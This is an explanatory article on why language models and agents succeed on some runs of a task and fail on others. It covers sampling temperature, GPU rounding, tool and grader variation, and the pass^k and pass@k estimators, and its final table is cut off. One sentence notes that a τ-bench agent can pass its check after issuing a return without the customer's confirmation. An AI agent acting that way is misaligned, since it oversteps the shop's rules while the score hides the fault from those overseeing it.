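# Repeated-trial reliability of language models

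## Why the same input can succeed once and fail the next time

Repeated-trial reliability is the degree to which a language model completes the same task correctly every time it is run. A language model is a program that continues a text, and chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service systems all rely on one. Most of these systems choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A single run cannot show this variation, so researchers run each task several times. They mostly report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. These failures occur in ordinary use, and deliberate attempts to find inputs that break the system are a separate problem.

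### How a model draws its next word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write u_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities:

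$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the scores are unchanged. A lower T widens the gaps between scores and shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, while a higher T does the opposite. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention it means always choosing the token with the highest score. Even then, repeated runs can differ because of the hardware and software that serve the model.

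The software now draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, the software draws again, and this repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The model may write a correction later, but it cannot erase a token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of a whole text as the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

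Holtzman and colleagues found a reason to sample tokens, rather than always choose the most probable one, in experiments with GPT-2, a model from 2019. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text fell into repetitive loops. When they sampled from the full distribution, it became incoherent, which they attributed to the tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together have substantial probability. Their solution, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

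For newer systems, whether randomness helps depends on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding systems ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 issues from GitHub projects, with automated tests to check each fix. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. Lowering the temperature is therefore not a general fix, and it can substantially reduce some models' success rates.

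A random seed is the number from which a computer starts its sequence of random draws. With the same seed and everything else unchanged, the draws should repeat. Cohere, which sells access to language models, tells developers that using the same seed in consecutive requests yields the same tokens, but that model updates may invalidate the seed. Microsoft promises only a best effort and warns that identical requests can still produce different responses. Even when a fixed seed makes the model repeat its answer, it doesn't make a correct answer more likely, so a wrong answer will repeat too.

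### When a single token decides the answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and wants a one-word answer. The correct answer is "No", since 91 is 7 times 13. If the model, sampling at temperature 1, gives "No" a probability of 95% and "Yes" 5%, it will answer the same question wrongly in about one run in twenty.

The odds are 19 to 1, which means the two scores differ by about 2.94. Dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the odds become 19², or 361 to 1, at T = 0.5 and about 7.1 to 1 at T = 1.5.

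| Temperature | Odds for "No" | "No" | "Yes" | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 362 runs |
| 1.0 | 19 to 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20 runs |
| 1.5 | 7.1 to 1 | 87.7% | 12.3% | 8 runs |

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 at T = 1 would remove the failure, because the probability of "No" alone passes the threshold, so "Yes" is never sampled.

All of this helps only because the right token is the more likely one. If the two words swapped probabilities, a temperature of 0.5 would produce the right answer only about once in 362 tries. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) recorded a real case of this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. On a multiple-choice physics question, the model wrote out an equation whose value was 8.9 m/s², the correct option. When it had to state the result, the token "9", which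 began the wrong answer 9.8, had a probability of 54%, and "8" had 29%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the odds of "9" over "8" from about 1.9 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1.

The token that decides an answer can appear anywhere in the response. To find such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues swapped in, at each position in a response, every alternative token that had at least a 5% chance, and generated 30 continuations from each. In a question about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer through the first 33 tokens. At the 34th, the response named Mia Sara, and the continuations from there settled on her. A statistical test found at least one abrupt shift in 27% to 43% of responses on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, in 63% on a puzzle about the last letters of names, and in none on a simple coin-tracking exercise. These shares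 are rough because each set had only 30 questions, and they come from one model that is now several generations old.

A token that looks trivial can change the final answer. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model began its solution to an arithmetic problem with "There are 4 friends". When the next token was a comma, the solution left out the host of the birthday party, but when it was "invited", the solution counted the host and reached the right answer. "Invited" was already among the model's top three candidates. The experimenters adjusted the model's scores instead of sampling at random, so the example shows that both continuations are possible but not how often sampling would produce each one.

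High uncertainty at a position is also poor evidence that the position matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, gives the example of a model split between "company" and "company's", and treats such near-synonyms as false alarms because the solution continues in the same way after either. Distinguishing a decisive token from a choice of phrasing requires sampling many continuations from both branches.

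### Tasks, trials and the chance of success

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as one fixed problem with a rule for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether the trial succeeded. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a search function or a database, and acts on what they return.

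τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has all these parts. In one of its tasks a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The agent talks to the customer, looks up orders and changes the shop's database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent told the customer the required amounts. The result is 1 or 0. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, kept the instructions and the database identical from trial to trial, so only the sampling of messages could vary. They set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, which put the deliberate randomness on the customer's side of the conversation.

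A trial counts as a success if the grader accepts it, but graders make mistakes. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass their check after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules. Graders can also wrongly fail a trial. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

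The per-task success probability, p, is the chance that one trial of a given task succeeds. When a model simply answers a question, p is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts the grader would accept, where each text's probability comes from the token draws described earlier. There are too many such texts to add up, so in practice people estimate p by running trials and counting successes. Trials are like tosses of a weighted coin in that a failure doesn't make success more likely on the next one. This holds only if each trial starts afresh, because an agent that finds files left by its previous attempt is working on a different task.

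The number p describes a whole system, so it holds only while the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings and harness (the program that runs the agent's loop) stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues report that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-Bench-Verified issues in one harness and 34.9% of the same issues in another. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline's policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

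Users cannot always keep the sampling settings constant. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. A developer measuring p for such a model has to use settings that the provider chose and may change.

Every task has its own p, and an average conceals the differences. Take three tasks:

- Task A has p = 1 and succeeds on every trial.
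- Task B has p = 0.8.
- Task C has p = 0 and never succeeds.

If a system always succeeds on task A, succeeds on task B in 80% of trials, and always fails task C, its average success rate is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 60%. A single pass through the three tasks yields two successes 80% of the time and one success otherwise. When it yields two, A and B look identical, even though B will fail in one out of five trials on average. Three tasks with a 60% success rate each would have the same average, but any of them could succeed once and fail the next time. The average alone doesn't distinguish these two cases. It also doesn't show whether C is too hard for the system or the task itself is broken. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many trials, the task is most often at fault.

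Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks' success rates covered the whole range of difficulty, and the model failed some tasks every time. The researchers checked the descriptions of those tasks for mistakes.

### Repeating a task and taking steps within it

A single trial of an agent can include many steps. τ-bench allows up to 30 actions in one conversation, where an action is a tool call or a reply to the customer, and the whole conversation produces one result. Repeating the trial means running the whole conversation again from the original database, which produces a second result.

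Per-step reliability and repeated-trial reliability are easy to confuse because both calculations multiply probabilities. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each step has a 99% chance of succeeding regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the outcome. The chance that a single trial succeeds is then p = 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per step while customers see about one in four conversations fail. The chance that five separate trials all succeed is 0.74⁵, or about 0.22.

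Multiplying success probabilities is better justified for repeated trials than for the steps within one trial. Trials that each start afresh cannot influence each other, but each step within a trial depends on the text of earlier steps. An agent may notice and repair an error, which makes p, the probability that a trial succeeds, higher than the product of the step probabilities suggests. An early error may also mislead the agent in later steps, and Anthropic warns that mistakes in long agent runs can propagate and compound. Estimating p therefore requires complete trials.

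Bjarnason and colleagues give an example of how a small difference between runs can grow. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. The temperature was 0, so the initial difference did not come from random sampling, but a randomly sampled token would affect later steps in the same way. This is only one pair of runs, and they also differed in many tokens after the 94th, any of which may have mattered more.

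Runs usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, the median position of the first difference between two runs was the fifth token. An early difference is expected because every token is a chance to differ, and the first difference may not be the one that decides the outcome. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 office tasks ten times each, with a fixed prompt and tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, yet 77.1% of all runs were correct. Runs succeeded more often where the agents' choice and order of tools varied less, with a success rate of 90.2% where the sequence of tools was most stable from run to run and 61.2% where it was least stable. Differences in the details passed to the tools, such as the wording of a search, had no detectable relation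 to success.

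## What makes repeated runs differ

Two runs of the same task can differ for reasons other than random sampling. The server may add numbers in a different order, the hosting provider may use different machines, and tools may return new data. Tests of agents often add a simulated customer, which may phrase a message differently, and a grader that is itself a language model and may judge identical work differently. Real users don't encounter either one, so a developer who wants to know how a product behaves has to separate the variation caused by the simulated customer and grader from the agent's own.

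### Drawn tokens

The effect of sampling is easiest to see when nothing else can vary. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models as agents on their own hardware. The agents read patient records and could order a test, request a medicine or record a measurement. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times with the same instructions and records. Runs were identical on this hardware when the software always chose the most probable token, so the differences at higher temperatures came from sampling.

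At a temperature of 0.05, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 21 of the 50 tasks, and in 11 of those the orders differed between runs. At 0.7, it placed orders in 43 tasks, and they differed in all 43. In 26 of those, it placed orders in some runs but not in others. For Qwen3-4B, the count rose from 3 of 20 tasks to 10 of 20.

A temperature of 0.05 still leaves a lot of variation when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the odds between them are 1.1 to 1 at temperature 1, they are about 6.7 to 1 at 0.05, so the model still picks the less likely token about one time in eight. Both models are small, the researchers had compressed them further to save memory, and they failed most trials, so these rates are weak evidence about larger systems.

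### Arithmetic on the server

At temperature 0 the software draws nothing at random, yet hosted models still give different responses to the same request. The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 \;\to\; 1.00 + 0.004 \;\to\; 1.00$$

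$$1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) \;\to\; 1.00 + 0.008 \;\to\; 1.01$$

In the first line, 1.004 rounds back to 1.00 each time, so both small numbers are lost. In the second line, the small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. Such addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping affects the result.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change their total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 if one of them is added to 1 first. In FP32, a 32-bit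 format, both orders give the same total.

The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The server computes a batch's next tokens on a graphics processor (GPU), whose many cores work in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, explains that a large batch contains enough work for each core to compute whole sums. A small batch would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results, which groups the same numbers differently. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control.

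Yuan and colleagues instead write that parallel GPU threads may finish in a varying order, which would change the order of addition even if the batch stayed the same. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the calculations behind a model's answer almost never add numbers in the order in which cores finish. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that matched to the last bit, but multiplying a single row alone gave a different result from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048 rows. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of the differences.

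The best evidence for the batch explanation is an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

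All 1,000 of the original texts had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". No single text appeared more than 78 times, so the 992 must have split many more times later. These counts show how often the text changes, but they can't be used as a failure rate because both birthplaces are correct and the answers were not graded.

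Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded this in two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". The rest of the two answers could then diverge, as happens when sampling picks different tokens.

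### How much temperature-zero results vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or a little under three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, although more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere in their text. Most of these differences either did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the average.

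Each configuration is a slightly different system, so these were not identical reruns. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested conditions closer to what a customer sees, sending the same questions ten times to five hosted models with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the best run scored up to 15 points above the worst.

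Answers to individual questions vary more between runs than total scores do. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a median score of 69% on 100 college mathematics questions. It answered 88% correctly in at least one of the ten runs but only 44% in all ten. On a set of logic puzzles, it answered 99.6% correctly every time. Some of the variation in mathematics may come from the program that extracted the final answers, which relied on many hard-coded rules and could have misread unusual phrasing.

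These models are now old, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found score variation at temperature 0 across 60,000 agent runs. Variation was minor in the data-processing tasks covered by *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), where about 1% to 7% of outputs differed in wording and a model acting as grader judged more than 99% of outputs equivalent. Response length is one likely reason for such contrasts, since Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs varied more.

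When sampling is on, rounding matters much less. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0.7 and averaged 64 attempts at each competition problem. For every model, the standard deviation of the averages across six configurations was below one point. Sampling alone could produce a spread of that size, and one model's spread was larger in FP32 than in BF16.

### What identical arithmetic costs

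Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up their sums the same way whatever the load. Engineers call such kernels batch-invariant. The hardest case is attention, the step in which a model combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might cut the sum into four pieces of 250, and into a different number when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, which in this case leaves a last piece of 232. The grouping then depends on the length of the text, not on the other requests.

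Batch-invariant kernels cannot use the fastest method for some batch sizes. The batch-invariant matrix multiplications ran about 20% slower than the standard library. Thinking Machines Lab also timed a one-GPU server running Qwen3-8B as it produced 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The default software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the default. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the gap to unoptimised software. LMSYS has since built batch-invariant kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

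Another option is to compute with more precise numbers. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model's weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one at a time, just before each calculation. Higher precision reduces the rounding error but doesn't eliminate it, and the order of addition can still change. In FP32, 2.2% of the answers to the 500 mathematics problems still diverged across configurations, and with LayerCast up to 3.4% did.

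### The hosting provider

Companies that host the same open model each choose their own GPUs, number format and serving software, so two hosts can return different answers at temperature 0 even if both use batch-invariant kernels. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels give repeatable results only within one type of GPU. It proposes ReproFuse, a system that also matches results between GPU types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation, which multiplies and adds in a single step.

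How a model is hosted can affect whether its results repeat. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding it up, its results repeated exactly, whereas the hosted version's results varied. They could not inspect the commercial services, so they could only guess at possible causes, such as batching, splitting long prompts into parts, and reusing stored calculations from earlier requests.

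They also found that GPT-3.5 varied less after they had trained it further on their own questions. They suspect this is because the private version did not share batches with other customers. The extra training may also have made the model more certain of its answers, leaving fewer near-ties. The results fit either explanation.

The per-task success probability p is a property of the whole system, so it may change with the provider. It may also vary within one provider that spreads requests over several kinds of machine. An estimate of p from such a provider is an average over the machines that handled the requests, and it can change when the provider replaces them.

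### Tools and live data

An agent adds each tool's output to the text the model reads. If a search index has gained a page since the last run, a price has changed, or a request has timed out, the model continues from a different text. The two runs can then diverge even with identical arithmetic and no sampling.

Researchers usually remove this source of variation to study the model, as Yagubyan did by using tools that don't change. The medical test that Bellibatlu and colleagues used goes further and never carries out orders. It only checks that each request is readable and reports success to the agent, leaving the patient records unchanged. In a working hospital system, an order from the first run would still be in the records when the second run began.

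The simplification can also hide failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that agents sent the same kind of order to different addresses in different runs. When the researchers tried those addresses on the real record server, it rejected one, although the agent had received a message that the order succeeded. None of these experiments measures how much variation live data adds, so a service that depends on live data may behave less consistently than the systems tested.

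### How an early difference grows in an agent

A flipped token may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it may change a tool call and therefore the tool's output. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) traces this process in a deployed agent that answers questions about software products. The agent decides what to search for in the documentation, how many searches to run at once and when to stop.

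In one example, a user asked about admin and usage reporting in a product. One run began with four parallel searches, some of them about audit logs and analytics. Another began with three, focused on admin reporting and types of report. The two runs therefore retrieved different pages, and each based its later searches and final answer on the pages it had found. On a different question, one run searched the documentation while another answered without searching.

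Gupta and colleagues ran each of 739 questions ten times, with the model, tools, settings and documents unchanged. Each question had one documentation page that answers it, and a run succeeded if the agent retrieved that page. Overall, 61.5% of runs succeeded. The agent found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. For the 18.5% of questions with mixed results, it found the page in a little over half of the runs. These rates measure search success rather than answer accuracy, since a correct answer may also draw on a different page.

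To find out where runs separate, Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs of the same question. A language model judged that the answers differed in substance in about a quarter of the pairs (8,092). For each of these, a program looked for the first step at which the two runs differed.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
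| Other differences in searching | 23.9% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Searching accounts for 43.9% of pairs in total, more than twice the share that differed only in the final answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers could replace such planning decisions with fixed rules, but they have not tested whether that would help.

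The shares depend on how the program detects a difference. Any change in the number of searches counts, but a change in their wording counts as a separate plan only if the texts' similarity falls below a fixed threshold. Gupta and colleagues did not try other thresholds. They also excluded pairs of runs whose answers agreed, so we don't know how often those pairs also began with different numbers of searches. If that happened just as often, the number of searches would not explain why answers differ.

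Writing the final answer can introduce contradictions even when the searches match. Of the 1,454 pairs that searched in the same way and differed only in the answer, 185 contradicted each other on a fact. When asked what a development sandbox is, one run said that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and another said they can be reset with caution. Constraining the searches would not prevent such contradictions.

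### Choosing tools and filling in the details

A tool call has two parts: the choice of tool and the details passed to it, called arguments. Yagubyan measured how consistent each part was over 1,140 runs at temperature 1. For the choice of tools, he counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, and divided by the length of the longer list. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and schedules a meeting, and another skips the lookup, the distance is 1/3 and the similarity is 0.67. For the arguments, he divided the number that two runs share by the number of distinct arguments across both.

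The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The gap may partly reflect how the second figure was calculated, because two runs that call different tools at the same step usually share no arguments there. On vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", similarity was 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for arguments, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. The wording of a request affected the similarity of arguments more than the choice among the six models did.

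Yagubyan found that when repeated runs made different tool calls, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time, and he recommends that developers monitor those steps. But even his hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. Longer tasks would better test whether runs tend to diverge early.

Whether it is harmless for a tool call's arguments to vary between runs depends on what the tool does with them. Varied arguments did no detectable harm in the office tasks, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but in medical tasks the details can be essential. In 28 of the 43 tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B placed orders at temperature 0.7, the runs differed in a recorded value, a dose or the substance to test for.

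### A simulated user

A simulated customer is usually a second language model, as in τ-bench, and its replies are also sampled. If it mentions a detail in one run and omits it in another, the same agent can succeed in the first run and fail in the second.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested whether errors by the simulated user distort agents' scores. Their benchmark, built at Apple, has 258 tasks in which a user shares images and asks an agent to act on them. GPT-5.4 plays the user from a script, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks afterwards whether the user behaved correctly. Two agents, Kimi 2.6 and GPT-5.4 at its high thinking setting, each succeeded on 41.5% of tasks. After the researchers excluded conversations with a faulty user, Kimi scored 41.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 45.8%.

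That is a noticeable gap between two agents that had tied, although the overall ranking of models barely changed. The gap is hard to interpret because the removals left each agent with a different set of tasks. Sonnet also did poorly at checking the user. A human reviewer found a faulty user in 10 of 100 conversations. Sonnet caught only four of those and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90.

### A grader that is itself a model

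A language model that grades an agent's work can grade the same work differently the second time. Ma and colleagues measured this by grading the same recorded conversations three times. They also ran the whole test three times, with a new user, a new agent run and a new grading each time.

| Agent | Standard deviation over three full reruns | Standard deviation over three gradings of the same records |
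|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

The variation between full reruns includes the grader's variation. If the sources are independent, their variances add, so the grader's part can be removed by subtracting variances, but not by subtracting standard deviations. For GPT-5.4 this leaves 1.21² − 0.95², or about 0.56, which is a standard deviation of 0.75 points for the agent and the simulated user together. For Kimi the same subtraction gives a negative number, which is impossible for a real variance. Three repeats are too few to split the variation reliably, but the figures suggest that the grader contributes a good part of it in this test.

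The average score can also stay the same when the results of many individual tasks change. If ten tasks switch from success to failure and ten others switch from failure to success, the score is unchanged. The standard deviations above therefore don't show how many task results changed between runs.

Replacing the grader changed the results much more than rerunning the same one. On the same recorded runs, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 48.8% when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53.5% by Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% by a Qwen model. Sonnet was the strictest of the three, and when three people judged 100 conversations, it failed 12 of the 44 that the majority had passed and passed 2 of the 56 that the majority had failed. A team that switches graders between two measurements could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in the agent.

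A program with a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same record, which removes this source of variation. But its verdict can be too coarse to reflect differences between runs. The medical test uses such a program. In 22 of the 43 tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B placed orders at temperature 0.7, the program marked all five runs as failures even though the orders differed between runs.

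## Two measures: success every time and success at least once

After grading, each task has a record such as eight successes in ten trials. Researchers summarize these records with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k trials succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Both are averaged over the tasks in the test and can be computed from the same trials, but they suit different uses, and the simplest way to estimate them is biased.

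### From one task's p to both measures

If a task has success probability p and its trials are independent, k trials all succeed with probability p^k. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Write E for the average over tasks:

$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k = E\left[p^k\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - E\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass^k falls or stays level, while pass@k rises or stays level.

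In the earlier example, three tasks with p = 1, 0.8 and 0 have an average success rate of 60%. For k = 3, pass^3 is (1 + 0.512 + 0)/3, or 50.4%, and pass@3 is (1 + 0.992 + 0)/3, or 66.4%. Calculating pass^k means raising each task's p to the power k and then averaging the results. Because of the caret, people may instead raise the average success rate to the power k, which would give 0.6³, or 21.6%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that using a pooled average generally gives a different quantity.

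### A checker that can pick the good attempt

pass@k comes from code generation. A model writes k programs for the same problem, automated tests run each one, and the user keeps a program that passes. One success is enough because the tests show which program it is. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard way of estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

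A high pass@k helps a user only if the checker is available when the system is in use and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can throw away nine bad drafts, but an agent that cancels the wrong order on its first attempt has already changed the shop's records, and a correct second attempt may not undo that. Retries also take time and money, which Milletarì and Kundu count as a drawback for long tasks.

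Grading errors matter more as k grows. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of faulty programs. A model that can never solve a problem would still have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, chance of having at least one of 50 attempts accepted. Wrong rejections distort pass^k instead. If a grader fails 2% of correct runs, an agent that never makes a mistake has a measured pass^50 of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

### A user who gets one attempt

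Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where a company has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again and does not pick the best of several conversations.

A customer with one request gets one trial, which succeeds with probability p. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with one request therefore needs to know p, the average success rate. The measure pass^k is the chance that k trials all succeed, for example that k customers with the same request all get the right result. It is more useful to a company that has to correct every failure.

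An improvement in a model can show up in one measure and not in another. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on about 500 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose from about 52% to about 61%. The difference was no longer statistically significant in pass@5, and the two versions were nearly equal in pass@20. This suggests that the training mostly raised p on tasks the original model could already solve occasionally, and made few new tasks solvable.

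### Counting subsets of trials

Nobody knows p exactly, so both measures have to be estimated from n trials of a task, c of which succeeded. The method is to look at every way of choosing k of the n trials. The number of ways is C(n, k), read "n choose k". All k chosen trials are successes only if they all come from the c successes, and there are C(c, k) ways to choose them like that. They are all failures in C(n − c, k) ways. This gives the two estimates that Yao and colleagues state, for one task:

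$$\text{estimate of } p^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{estimate of } 1-(1-p)^k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and succeeds on the first, third and fourth trials. Five trials form ten pairs. Three of those pairs contain two successes (first and third, first and fourth, third and fourth), so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10. Only one pair, the second and fifth trials, contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10.

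These estimates are unbiased, which means that their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would approach the true value. Any k of the n trials, chosen before they are run, are independent, so they all succeed with probability p^k. If a subset scores 1 when all its trials succeed and 0 otherwise, its average score is p^k. The estimate is the mean of these scores over all subsets of k trials, so it has the same average. The subsets overlap, which makes their scores correlated, but correlation affects only the estimate's spread, not its average.

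The method needs at least k trials, as does any other unbiased estimate of p^k. The average value of any estimate based on n independent trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so it cannot equal p^k for every p when k is larger than n. A developer who runs ten trials and reports pass^100 is relying on a further assumption about p.

### Why the simpler estimate is too high

The plug-in estimate of the chance of k successes in k trials is the observed success rate, c/n, raised to the power k. It is simple to calculate, but it can be too high on average. For a task with p = 0.5, the true chance of two successes in two trials is 25%, but the plug-in estimate from three trials averages about 33%.

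| Successes in three trials | Chance | Plug-in estimate | Subset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 11.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The plug-in estimate averages 1/3, not 1/4. Milletarì and Kundu trace the excess to reused trials. Squaring c/n gives the chance that two trials drawn with replacement from the three both succeed, so the same trial can be drawn twice. Three of the nine possible ordered pairs match a trial with itself. These pairs give no information about whether success repeats, yet they count as two successes with probability 0.5 instead of 0.25. The average is therefore (3 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25)/9, or 1/3.

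More trials shrink the bias. With 30 trials instead of three, the plug-in estimate in this example averages 25.8%. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low because it reuses failures instead of successes. With three trials, it averages 66.7%, while the true pass@2 is 75%.

### Eight successes in ten trials

The two estimates can differ greatly when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a framework from PayPal for testing agents on simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

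If p really is 0.8, then 16.8% is exactly right and the unbiased estimate is far too low. That is compatible with being unbiased, as the full list of possible outcomes shows:

| Successes in ten trials | Chance if p = 0.8 | Subset estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
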